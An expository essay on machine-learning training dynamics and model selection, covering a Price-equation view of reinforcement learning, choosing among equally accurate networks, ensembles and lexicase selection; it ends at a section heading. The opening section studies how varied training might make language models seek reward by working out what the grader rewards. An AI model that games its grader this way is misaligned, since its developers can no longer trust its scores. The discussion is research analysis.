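Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes reinforcement learning as selecting patterns of thought by the behaviour they cause. If picking up rubbish earns a reward, training strengthens whatever parts of the network make the model do it, whether or not those parts do anything else.

A short calculation shows how a trait can spread in this way. Suppose a model gives answer i to a question with probability pᵢ and receives reward rᵢ for it. In the simplest description of reinforcement learning, a training step of size η changes that probability by ηpᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. Let zᵢ be 1 if the answer shows some trait, such as a confident tone, and 0 if it does not. The trait's overall frequency, z̄ = Σ pᵢzᵢ, then changes by

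Δz̄ = η Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)zᵢ = η Cov(r, z).

A trait spreads if answers that show it tend to earn more reward than others, even if the trait itself contributes nothing to the reward. Suppose 20% of answers have a confident tone and earn 0.7 on average, while the others earn 0.5. The covariance between tone and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.032, so the tone becomes more common. The confident answers may earn more only because the model sounds confident when it is right. If just 1% of answers had this tone, the covariance would be about 0.002, and the tone would spread about 16 times more slowly. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the same advantage for common traits as "rich-get-richer" dynamics, which make the model's state before reinforcement learning important for the result.

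Biologists know this relationship as the Price equation, which in its full form also allows for changes in the trait between generations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for reinforcement learning and tested it on language models trained with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the group. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes in the models' traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a related framework that aims to identify which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups.

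The simple equation treats every answer separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all its tasks. Rewarding an approach on one task can therefore make it more common on others. For this reason, van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with total computing held fixed, will favour strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because a model can work out what the grader will reward, and do that, in programming, mathematics and customer service.

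A toy calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model trains equally often on K kinds of task. For each kind, there is a local method that works only there, and there is also a general strategy that works everywhere. Both earn a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. At first, the model uses the right local method in 1% of attempts and the general strategy in 0.01%. Training can strengthen an approach only when the model tries it, and the gain is also proportional to its current share, so a rare approach with share p grows by about p² per step, if we choose the unit of time suitably. It takes about 1/p steps to become common. A local method gains only from its own kind of task, so it takes K times as long:

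| Kinds of task | Steps for local methods to spread | Steps for the general strategy to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Whichever approach spreads first then stops the other from spreading, because once nearly every attempt succeeds, no approach earns more reward than average. The general strategy wins if K is greater than the ratio of the two starting shares, which is 100 here. If it started out ten times rarer, ten times as many kinds of task would make up for that. *Physics of RL*, an essay that presents an earlier toy model of reward-seeking, reports a similar trade-off, with a boundary that is nearly straight when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

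In the video game CoinRun, varying the coin's position during training removed the unintended aim, because the two aims then earned different rewards. If reward-seeking and the intended aim both earn full reward on every new kind of task, more varied training changes only how quickly each spreads.

The argument depends on how well different approaches transfer. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well, yet has nothing to do with seeking reward. Careful reasoning and following instructions should benefit from variety too, so varied training might strengthen these instead of reward seeking. If practice on one kind of task also improves the local methods for others, those methods are held back less by each getting only a small share of the training. Which approach becomes dominant then depends on how common each one was at the start, how far it transfers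 and whether the grader makes mistakes that favour it.

The experimental evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of an o3 training run followed the grader more strongly. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in size, data and training, so many things could explain the different results. Testing the prediction directly would require changing the variety of tasks while holding the amount of training fixed. Both studies instead compared checkpoints from before and after more training.

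## Choosing among finished networks with the same average

Developers can only partly predict which solution a training run will reach, so they often train several networks and choose among them afterwards. If their average scores are nearly equal, developers need a second criterion. If they score every network on it and keep the best, the winner's score is usually partly luck, and a real gain on one criterion may not extend to another.

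### A procedure for choosing

A careful choice takes four steps:

1. Decide how close two averages must be to count as equal.
2. Produce candidates that are likely to differ, and discard any whose average falls outside the tolerance.
3. Write down a second criterion before looking at any results for it.
4. Score the candidates on one set of cases, pick the best, and score that one alone on a second set.

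The tolerance should at least cover the noise in the test. Suppose that on 1,000 of 10,000 test cases, one of two networks is right and the other is wrong. The difference in their accuracy then has a standard error of about √1,000 ≈ 32 cases, or 0.32 percentage points, so a tolerance of 0.1 points would eliminate many networks that are as good as the leader. A wider tolerance admits more candidates, but some of them may really be less accurate.

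Changing the seed is the easiest way to get new candidates, but even a tiny change to one starting weight can be enough. On CIFAR-10, Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001, and the finished network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. But candidates that differ only in their seed can all share a weakness, as the copies of BERT did on passive sentences. A different optimiser, architecture or pretrained starting point may produce more varied candidates.

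The second set of cases gives a fair estimate only if it plays no part in the choice. If a developer is disappointed by the winner's result there and switches to the runner-up, the second set has influenced the choice, and a fair estimate requires a third set.

### What the second criterion can be

The right criterion depends on how people will use the network and on what data the developer can get.

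| Criterion | What the developer needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on shifted data | Labelled cases from a new source, or altered copies of existing ones | The shift in actual use may be different |
| Accuracy in the worst subgroup | The group each case belongs to | Scores for small groups are noisy |
| Fairness between groups | Group membership and a measure of fairness | Different measures can favour different networks |
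| Simplicity | A way to measure it, but no new data | Shortcuts are often simple |
| Stability | Repeated runs or slightly altered inputs | A network can be consistently wrong |

Noise is a serious problem when comparing networks on subgroups. In a group of 100 cases with an error rate of 10%, the best of 50 equally good networks could seem almost seven percentage points better than average by luck alone.

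Simplicity is easy to measure, and it is most useful when the developer has reason to expect the right solution to be simple. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, cite earlier work that chose among near-optimal models by sparsity, which means using few inputs, or by monotonicity. A credit model that is monotonic in income, for example, never lowers an applicant's score because their income is higher. Choosing a monotonic model rules out some behaviour the developer knows is wrong, which a general preference for simple functions may not do.

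A criterion that needs no labels may have little to do with accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied networks that adjust some of their weights to new, unlabelled images. The adjustment lowers entropy, a measure of how uncertain the network's predictions are. Across five seeds on heavily blurred photographs, the final entropy was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Choosing the seed with the lowest entropy would have given an accuracy of 34.6%, below the average of 38.4%.

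### The best of 50 networks

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues tested on pixelated images show how much a choice can gain. Their accuracy on these images had a mean of 19.7% and a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, we can expect the best of 50 to be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean:

19.7 + 2.25 × 2.4 = 25.1%.

The gain from extra runs soon shrinks. The best of ten networks would score about 23.4%, and the best of 1,000 about 27.5%, if the bell curve held that far from the mean. Going from 50 runs to 1,000, 20 times as many, would raise the best score by 2.4 points.

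The gain on pixelated images is real, since chance accounts for very little of the spread, but it may not carry over to other kinds of damage. D'Amour and colleagues also tested the networks on images with motion blur, altered contrast or altered brightness, and found only weak correlations between the scores on different tests. Every 95% confidence interval included zero, which with 50 networks means that each measured correlation was smaller than about 0.28 in magnitude.

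If two scores have correlation r, a network that is z standard deviations above average on one should be about rz standard deviations above average on the other. Even with a correlation of 0.28, the pixelation winner would be expected to score only 0.63 standard deviations above average on the contrast test. The standard deviation on that test was 0.8 points, so the expected gain is about half a point, or zero if the true correlation is zero.

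Jordan found much the same with 1,000 copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18. For most pairs of test sets, including shifted ones, the correlation between the copies' scores was below 0.1. The exception was a correlation of about 0.37 between ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images. A stress test therefore helps predict how a network will handle a shift that closely resembles the test, but not how robust it is in general. A developer who expects several kinds of shift can choose the network with the best average score across them, though the gain on each will usually be smaller.

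### How selection inflates the winner's score

When many candidates take the same test, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies have variance σ², and the test adds independent noise with variance v. If both follow a bell curve, then

expected true lead = measured lead × σ²/(σ² + v),

where each lead is over the average candidate.

Suppose the developer had tested the 50 networks on only 500 pixelated images. Noise could then have a standard deviation of as much as 1.8 points, which would raise the standard deviation of the measured scores from 2.4 to 3.0. The winner would score about 26.4%, which is 2.4 points above its true accuracy of about 24.0%. The small test would also lead to a worse choice, since the full test would probably have found a network with a true accuracy of about 25.1%.

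Testing the winner on fresh images corrects its inflated score but does not recover any better network that the small test missed. A developer with limited data therefore has to balance the number of images used to choose a network against the number kept for testing the winner.

### When rerunning training helps

Developers often rerun training just to get a higher ordinary score. The formula shows whether the extra runs are worthwhile for that purpose. They are not worthwhile for fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, because σ² is close to zero and a network that scores higher through a lucky seed loses its advantage on new images.

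Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, reported large gains from this strategy. They fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four language tasks, changing only the order of the training cases and the starting weights of the final layer. The best runs had higher validation scores than any BERT result they found in earlier work:

| Task | Runs | Validation cases | Best earlier score | Best rerun |
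|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 625 | 409 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 625 | 277 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 625 | 1,043 | 62.1 | 67.6 |
| SST (is a comment positive or negative?) | 225 | 873 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

The winners were scored on the same data used to choose them, so these figures are probably too high. On 277 cases, the score of a network with 70% accuracy could vary by luck with a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points. The best of 625 equally good networks could then score more than eight points above their average, which is more than the gain on RTE. The scores alone therefore do not show how much better the winning network was.

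Jordan separated luck from quality by comparing the validation scores of repeated BERT-base and BERT-large runs on MRPC with their scores on 1,725 separate test cases. For BERT-base, the top 15% of runs on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data. Validation and test scores were much more closely related for BERT-large. Applied to Jordan's estimates, the formula gives the real share of a run's validation lead as about 2% for BERT-base and about 60% for BERT-large.

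The difference comes from unstable training. Some of Dodge and colleagues' runs on the three smaller tasks failed partway through and ended up little better than always giving the most common answer. Rerunning training is a good way to avoid such failures, but it takes only a few runs. Dodge and colleagues also found that they could often recognise poor runs early, so a developer can stop them and use the computing for others. Fixing the instability may take even less computing. Jordan cites work by Mosbach and colleagues that recommends raising the learning rate gradually at the start, training for longer with smaller steps, and correcting a bias in Adam's early updates.

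Dodge and colleagues also argue that some seeds are better than others. They compared the best and worst seeds for each source of randomness on each task, and found a statistically significant difference in all eight comparisons. But they picked these seeds because their scores were extreme. A cautious correction for the 300 possible pairs among 25 seeds leaves only two of the eight differences significant. The evidence across tasks is better, because one set of starting weights for the final layer came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. If performance on the tasks were unrelated, the chance of any of the 25 seeds finishing in the top three on all four would be about 0.5%.

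### Making candidates differ on purpose

If every training run finds the same shortcut, more runs won't produce a network worth choosing. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which trains candidates to differ and then uses a few labels to choose one. In the paper's example, a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand can get every photograph right by using either the animal or the background.

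DivDis uses one network with several output layers, called heads, which share the earlier layers. Each head learns to fit the labelled photographs. The developer also supplies unlabelled photographs from the new setting, and training penalises the mutual information between the heads' answers to them. For two heads with answers a and b, this is

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum covers every pair of possible answers. It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. A further penalty stops a head from giving the same label to every unlabelled photograph.

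Rewarding disagreement alone could produce two heads that rely on the same feature but always give opposite answers on the new photographs. Suppose these unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head and its opposite disagree on every photograph, but their mutual information is one bit, the highest possible with two labels. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background disagree on only half the photographs, but their mutual information is zero, so this pair receives the lower penalty.

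To choose a head, the developer labels the photographs on which the heads' predictions differ most and keeps the head that gets the most right. One photograph of a cow on sand could be enough here. In general, the number of labels needed depends on how far apart the candidates are. If the best of N heads leads the next best by Δ in accuracy, a standard bound shows that

m = (2/Δ²) ln((N − 1)/δ)

randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best with probability at least 1 − δ. For two heads and a 95% chance of success, this is 24 labels if the gap is 50 points but about 2,400 if it is five. A few labels are therefore enough only if the candidates differ a great deal, which new seeds alone may not achieve.

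Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs. In the training pictures, every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. They measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Combining the answers of two ordinary networks in an ensemble gave 34.8%. Using labels to choose between two ordinary networks gave 36.0%, and using them to choose between two DivDis heads gave 82.4%. Almost all of the gain came from having a better candidate to choose. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, DivDis reached 90.4% at a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images.

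DivDis did less well on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities. When the researchers tuned each method using labels for the worst group, DivDis scored 55.0% on that group and the best competing method scored 81.1%. When they tuned them using only average accuracy, DivDis still scored 55.0% and the best competing method scored 40.6%. DivDis was the better choice only if the developer had no group labels for tuning.

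*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced D-BAT, a method similar to DivDis that trains separate networks to agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that both methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the shortcut was right on half of the unlabelled cases, and D-BAT when it was wrong on all of them. At other proportions, accuracy fell by as much as 30 points. Switching from the best architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two candidates did not meaningfully improve results.

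Benoit and colleagues assumed that the developer always picks the best candidate, so these failures happened because no candidate was good enough. To avoid them, a developer needs to know roughly how often the shortcut works in the unlabelled data, which is hard without knowing what the shortcut is. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a version that needs no separate set of unlabelled data.

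A later method, HyRe, weights the heads instead of choosing one. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) applies it to reward models, which predict which of two answers a person will prefer. People have different preferences, so different heads may be right for different people. HyRe gives head k a weight proportional to e^(−Lₖ), where Lₖ is the number of errors that head makes on a few labelled examples. A head with no errors gets about 7.4 times the weight of a head with two.

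On RewardBench, a collection of preference tests, the original model with about 2 billion weights scored 88.4%, and a plain average of 100 heads scored 87.1%. HyRe scored 86.5% with one labelled example from each type of test, 88.5% with five, and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weighting of the heads, chosen using the test answers, would have scored 93.1%, so the heads contained much more useful variety than HyRe could identify with ten examples per type. HyRe did no better than the plain average on four other datasets with shifts such as new camera locations. Lee and colleagues suggest that none of the heads behaved as those shifts required.

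### Choosing a less discriminatory model

Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that if two models are equally accurate, developers should choose the one that discriminates less. A fairer model is not always less accurate, though people often assume it is. If a fairer model is among the near-optimal ones, a developer who looks only at accuracy may miss it and accept discrimination that brings no benefit.

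Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job. Model A approves 600 from the first group and 450 from the second, so the second group's approval rate is 75% of the first's. Model B approves 580 and 480, so its ratio is 83%. The models could disagree on as few as 50 applicants. If each model is correct on 25 of those 50, the two are equally accurate. A US guideline for employers treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination, so A would fail this check and B would pass.

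Such alternatives matter in US employment law. An employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. The employer can defend the method by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that met the same need with less discriminatory effect. Such an alternative is more likely to exist when the near-optimal set is large. An April 2025 executive order made these cases a low priority for federal agencies, but it did not repeal the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

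One objection is that the search has no natural end. If the gap between two groups' approval rates has a standard deviation of one point across training runs, the best of ten runs will reduce it by about 1.5 points, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by 3.2. Each further reduction of a point or less takes ten times as many runs, so a reasonable duty to search would need a limit. The developer also has to check the chosen model on new applicants, because part of the improvement will be luck. It is also legally disputed whether choosing a model for its effect on a protected group is unequal treatment.

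Another objection is that the final choice may still be arbitrary for individuals. Black and colleagues ask how a developer can justify rejecting someone if an equally accurate model would have accepted that person. Choosing B gives a reason for the difference between the groups, but not for every decision, because several models may be as accurate and fair as B and accept different people. A developer could also use the freedom to choose among equally accurate models to hide intentional discrimination, by choosing a harmful one and pointing to its accuracy.

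### Combining several networks

Instead of choosing one network, a developer can take a majority vote of several or average their predictions. The result then depends much less on the seed. Suppose 70% of training runs would approve a particular applicant. A single network has a 30% chance of rejecting this person, but a majority vote of 51 networks has only about a 0.1% chance. An applicant whom half the runs would approve still has a 50% chance of rejection, but a close vote shows the developer that a person should review the case.

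Voting also improves accuracy when networks make different mistakes and most of them are right. Jordan trained two groups of CIFAR-10 networks that both averaged 87.5% accuracy. One group trained on a fifth of the data, and the other trained without altered copies of the images. Combining many networks raised accuracy to 89.8% for the first group and 91.2% for the second. The second group's accuracy also varied more between runs. So one training procedure can produce a better ensemble than another when their single networks have the same average accuracy.

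But voting makes things worse if only a minority of the networks have found the right solution. On the HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects, the copies of BERT averaged 19%, while the best scored 66%. A vote would mostly repeat the majority's mistakes. A developer with a few hundred labeled pairs like these would do much better to pick one of the best copies.

In *A 6 or a 9?*, Zuin and Veloso (2025) combine the two approaches for data in tables. They train many models on different subsets of the input features and keep those with nearly equal scores. They then group these models by which features seem to matter most to each, choose contrasting models from different groups, and combine their predictions by voting. This improved results by up to 0.20 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The gains came when a large share of the possible models were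 near-optimal; a small set left fewer different solutions to combine.

They also use disagreement among the chosen models as a warning that new data may not resemble the training data. A developer who deploys only one network can do the same by running a few of the others in the background. Agreement is less informative, since all the networks may rely on the same shortcut.

The main drawback of an ensemble is that every prediction requires running several networks. Sharing most of the weights reduces the extra computation. HyRe's 100 heads added only 0.03% to the size of the model, and Shamsi and colleagues' method keeps several copies of only a small set of weights. In their tests on one image at a time, combining several adjusted copies improved accuracy by two to three points over adjusting a single network.

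### Constraining the solution before training

Choosing among networks or combining them helps little if almost all of them fail. The best of 50 ResNet-50 networks would get about 25% of pixelated images right, while BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images, averaged 55.5%. BiT was also more accurate on ordinary images, so this is not a comparison between networks with equal scores. Still, a developer who needed to classify pixelated images would gain more from changing the training procedure than from choosing among the networks it produces.

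A developer who knows in advance what the network must do can often build that requirement in. For example, a credit model can be designed so that its score rises with income, so the developer doesn't have to search for a training run that happens to produce a network with this property. If the requirement concerns particular groups or cases, the developer can use worst-group training, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, or lexicase selection, which compares candidates one case at a time.

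The constraint can also make the finished network easier to inspect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Much of its computation passes through a layer trained to represent more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand, and a separate part carries whatever the concepts miss. In experiments that varied training compute by a factor of about 1,000, the constraint reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. A developer can see which concepts contributed to an answer and strengthen or weaken them without retraining, but still has to decide which concepts the model should rely on.

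Heljakka and colleagues point out that developers can add constraints only for problems they have already noticed, so a network that satisfies every constraint may still differ from others with the same score in ways nobody has tested. They therefore recommend measuring and reporting these differences instead of assuming that one network is the correct model. A developer can constrain training for the known requirements, train several networks, and choose one only if the remaining differences are large enough to measure on the available data. Otherwise, combining the networks is safer than choosing one because of a small lead.

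## Selecting on individual cases instead of the average

A second criterion can distinguish equal-scoring networks after training, but by then the average has already influenced which networks exist. During the search, lexicase selection, a method from evolutionary computation, and worst-group training use results on individual cases or groups instead of the overall average. The two methods can lead to opposite choices from the same candidates.

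### What a summed score can hide

Genetic programming is a form of evolutionary computation in which the candidate solutions are computer programs. It starts with a population of random programs. In each generation, it runs the programs on the training cases, picks some as parents and makes altered copies of them for the next generation. Most methods pick parents by total error, which ranks programs in the same order as average error.

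*A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection* (Geiger, Schweim and colleagues, 2026) describes selection on an aggregate score as a bottleneck, because it reduces everything known about a program to one number. Its calculator example comes from Lee Spector, who introduced lexicase selection in 2012. Suppose the calculator must add, subtract and multiply, and there are ten training cases for each operation. One early program adds perfectly but is off by 10 on each of the other 20 cases, so its total error is 200. Another makes rough guesses that are off by 6 on all 30 cases, for a total of 180. Selection by total error favours the second program and may eliminate the only working code for addition, which later programs could have built on.

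This argument applies best to problems where a solution must perform optimally on every case. *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, Spector and Matheson, 2014) calls these uncompromising problems. Building a calculator is one example, since accurate addition does not make up for wrong multiplication.

### How lexicase selection works

Lexicase selection chooses each parent as follows:

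1. Put all the training cases in a random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the lowest error on the first case.
3. Of those, keep only the candidates with the lowest error on the next case, and continue until one remains.
4. If several remain after the last case, pick one of them at random.

The order changes for every parent, so each case sometimes comes first. Consider three candidates with the same total error:

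| Candidate | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If case 1 or 2 comes first, A wins immediately, and if case 4 or 5 comes first, C does. If case 3 comes first, A and C both remain and the next case decides between them, so each wins half the time. B never wins, because on every case at least one other candidate has a lower error.

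Lexicase selection discards B regardless of what the errors measure. This is sensible if the task is exact arithmetic, because B gets every answer wrong, while A and C each solve three cases and together solve all five. But if the errors are distances in metres between a delivery robot and its target, B may be the only acceptable candidate, because it is never more than a metre off.

A candidate can also win despite a much worse mean error. In an example from Geiger and colleagues with five candidates and four cases, the candidate with the highest mean error, 3.25, wins a quarter of the time because it alone is best on one case. Another candidate ties for the lowest mean error, 1.75, but never wins. It is best on only one case, where it ties with three others, and one of those three beats it on each remaining case.

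Lexicase selection is less useful to a developer choosing between just two finished networks. It goes through the test cases in random order and, if each answer is either right or wrong, picks whichever network is right on the first case where they differ. Each network's chance of being picked is therefore the share of such cases that it gets right. Two networks with equal accuracy each get half of these cases right, so each has a 50% chance of being picked.

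### Tolerating small differences

Strict lexicase selection works badly when errors vary continuously, because exact ties are rare and the first case usually decides everything. A program with an error of 0.1000 on that case would eliminate one with 0.1001. A relaxed version, called epsilon-lexicase selection, keeps every candidate whose error e on case c satisfies

e ≤ e* + ε, where ε = median(|eᵢ − median(eᵢ)|).

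Here e* is the lowest error on the case, and the eᵢ are all the candidates' errors on it. The tolerance ε is the median distance of the errors from their median. On case 1 of the example, the errors are 0, 1 and 3, with a median of 1. Their distances from it are 1, 0 and 2, so the tolerance is 1, and B survives along with A. On case 3, the errors are 0, 1 and 0, so the tolerance is zero and B does not survive.

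Another variant compares candidates on small batches of cases instead of single ones. If the first batch contains cases 1 and 5, the errors add up to 3 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so B wins. Over all possible orders, the chances of winning are:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lexicase | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Batches of two cases | 37% | 27% | 37% |
| Tolerance from the formula, set once for all candidates | 23% | 53% | 23% |
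| Fixed tolerance of 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The relaxed versions of lexicase selection address the objection that it discards networks that perform evenly across cases, but the developer must also choose a tolerance. In this example, raising the tolerance from zero to one takes B from never winning to always winning.

### Whether specialists are useful parents

A and C are mild specialists. In *On the Importance of Specialists for Lexicase Selection*, Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2020) tested whether choosing specialists helps evolution or is just a side effect of lexicase selection. They evolved populations of 1,000 programs for up to 300 generations on exercises from introductory computer science textbooks. They compared lexicase selection with tournament selection, which picks seven programs at random and keeps the one with the lowest total error.

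A tournament can choose a parent from the worse half of the population only if all seven entrants come from that half. The chance of this is (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%. In the experiments the rate was 3.3%, because many programs had tied totals. Lexicase selection chose parents from the worse half 7.9% of the time. Each problem had at least 100 training cases, but lexicase selection rarely used more than 25 to choose a parent, so a program could do very badly on the rest and still be chosen.

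These parents are a small minority, but they can matter a lot. In one earlier run, 45 programs solved the problem in the same generation, and all had the same parent. That parent and its own parent were both in the worst quarter of their generations by total error.

Helmuth and colleagues tested the effect more systematically by removing the programs with the worst totals before each round of selection. On all eight problems, lexicase selection succeeded less often as they removed more programs. The removal significantly affected tournament selection on only two. Lexicase selection only chooses programs that are best, or tied for best, on at least one case, so the useful parents that this filter removed were specialists. Removing them usually also made the population less varied, which could have caused the decline. But on one problem, averaging a list of numbers, the success rate fell even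 though the population became more varied.

The effect of removing programs with poor totals depends partly on how the search alters programs. With a newer and more effective way of making changes, removing them made a significant difference on five of the eight problems and little or none on the other three.

They also built a method that chooses the program with the lowest total error on a random subset of cases, usually about a tenth of them. This gives specialists a chance but does not consider cases one by one. The number of successful runs out of 100 on five of the 11 problems they tried was:

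| Problem | Tournament | Random subset | Lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror Image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 41 | 88 | 87 |
| Compare String Lengths | 3 | 45 | 32 |
| Negative to Zero | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| X-Word Lines | 0 | 1 | 61 |

The random-subset method did significantly better than tournament selection on eight of the 11 problems, and lexicase selection did so on ten. But the random-subset method lost this advantage when it selected from groups of seven programs instead of the whole population. Tournament selection's weakness therefore comes partly from leaving most programs out of each comparison, not only from adding up errors.

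Helmuth and colleagues point out that a program that solves the whole problem can't be a specialist, because it passes every case. Specialists are valuable as parents because later generations may combine or extend their abilities. A developer choosing one finished network to deploy has no later generations, so the experiments don't show that a specialist is the right choice.

### Where lexicase selection works

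Geiger and colleagues reviewed 299 papers published between 2012 and 2025. Most are about writing programs (106 papers) or finding formulas that fit data (101), and fewer are about classification, logic circuits and robot control. The reviewers conclude that lexicase selection is most useful when a problem has distinct parts that require different skills. They recommend the strict version for discrete errors, the tolerant version for continuous ones, and batches if overfitting is a concern.

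Selecting on individual cases is often slow. With P candidates and C cases, choosing a full set of parents can take on the order of P²C comparisons, while methods that use a total need about PC. For 1,000 programs and 100 cases, that is 100 million comparisons instead of 100,000, although lexicase selection usually stops long before this limit. One faster method, DALex, gives the cases random weights for each selection and chooses the candidate with the lowest weighted total. The result is close to strict lexicase selection when the weights differ enormously, because the heaviest case dominates, and close to ordinary averaging when the weights are nearly equal.

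Programs produced by lexicase selection can also do poorly on unseen cases, because each selection may depend on only a few training cases. Geiger and colleagues add that there is little theory on the method and that most studies test a new variant on only one kind of problem. Despite its successes, lexicase selection has not become the default even in genetic programming.

### Combining lexicase selection with gradient descent

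Ding and Spector (2022), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection*, keep gradient descent but add a choice between several copies of the network:

1. Make four copies of the current network.
2. Divide the training images at random into four parts and train each copy on one part.
3. Put all the training images in a random order and go through them, eliminating copies that give a wrong answer until one remains.
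4. Use that copy as the starting point for the next round.

If all the remaining copies get an image wrong, the method picks one of those copies at random. This saves time early in training, when most answers are wrong, but it also makes many of the early choices random.

Ding and Spector use five cases to illustrate their reason for doing this. A network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on four cases and 0.1 on the fifth, for a total loss of 2.72. More training raises the four to 0.99 and leaves the fifth at 0.1, which lowers the loss to 2.34. A network that gave every right answer a probability of 0.6 could get all five cases right, but its loss would be 2.55, higher than the 2.34 of the network that gets the fifth case wrong.

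The example shows that loss and accuracy can rank networks differently, but gradient descent does not usually ignore the difficult case. The loss on a case is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right answer, and its slope is −1/p. The slope is nine times as steep at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9, so the case that the network gets wrong has the most influence on training. Training fails to improve that case only if improving it would harm the others enough for the gradients to cancel.

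Ding and Spector tested seven networks with three seeds each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Images | Networks that improved | Range of changes in accuracy (points) | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 of 7 | −0.39 to +0.68 | +0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 of 7 | −0.30 to +0.63 | +0.29 |
| SVHN | 5 of 7 | −0.20 to +0.19 | +0.01 |

The gains on both CIFAR collections were small but fairly consistent, except with MobileNetV2, a network designed to use few weights. The method made almost no difference on SVHN.

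On CIFAR-10, the researchers also replaced lexicase selection with a random choice of copy, keeping the amount of training the same. Averaged over the seven networks, random choice was 0.09 points better than ordinary training, and lexicase selection added another 0.25. Choosing the copy with the best average accuracy was no better than choosing at random. Most of the gain therefore came from selecting case by case rather than from extra training or selection in general.

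It is less clear why this helps. Ding and Spector suggest that the networks learn more varied internal features, but their evidence is the activity of one kind of network on 100 images. *Particularity* (2023) describes the selected copies as excelling on particular combinations of cases, even if their total loss is not the lowest. These experiments found higher average accuracy on held-out images, but they do not show whether the finished networks did better on rare or difficult groups.

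Ding and Spector say their method takes about four times as much computing as ordinary training. But their schedule adds up to 1,000 full passes through the training images instead of 200, five times as many, not counting the computing needed to get the answers used for selection. The four copies can train at the same time, so training need not take much longer. A developer could use the same computing to train five networks and combine their answers, but the experiments do not compare the method with that alternative.

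Selection is slow because it tests images one at a time, while modern processors are fastest when they handle many together. In *Lexicase Selection at Scale*, Ding, Boldi and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of tests by making the images that more copies had got wrong more likely to be tested early. They tried four versions on one network, VGG, using CIFAR-10. Accuracy was between 92.99% and 93.29%, compared with 93.34% for the original method, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But with 10,000 test images, only a drop of about 0.4 points or more would have been significant. The original method beat ordinary training by only about 0.5 points, so the faster versions could have lost much of that advantage without the test detecting it.

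Few researchers seem to have taken the method much further. Geiger and colleagues survey 299 papers but cite only three on optimising deep networks. They consider lexicase selection promising for searches in which a language model proposes changes to candidates, because language models tend to produce similar ideas, but they say this use is underexplored.

### Training on the worst group

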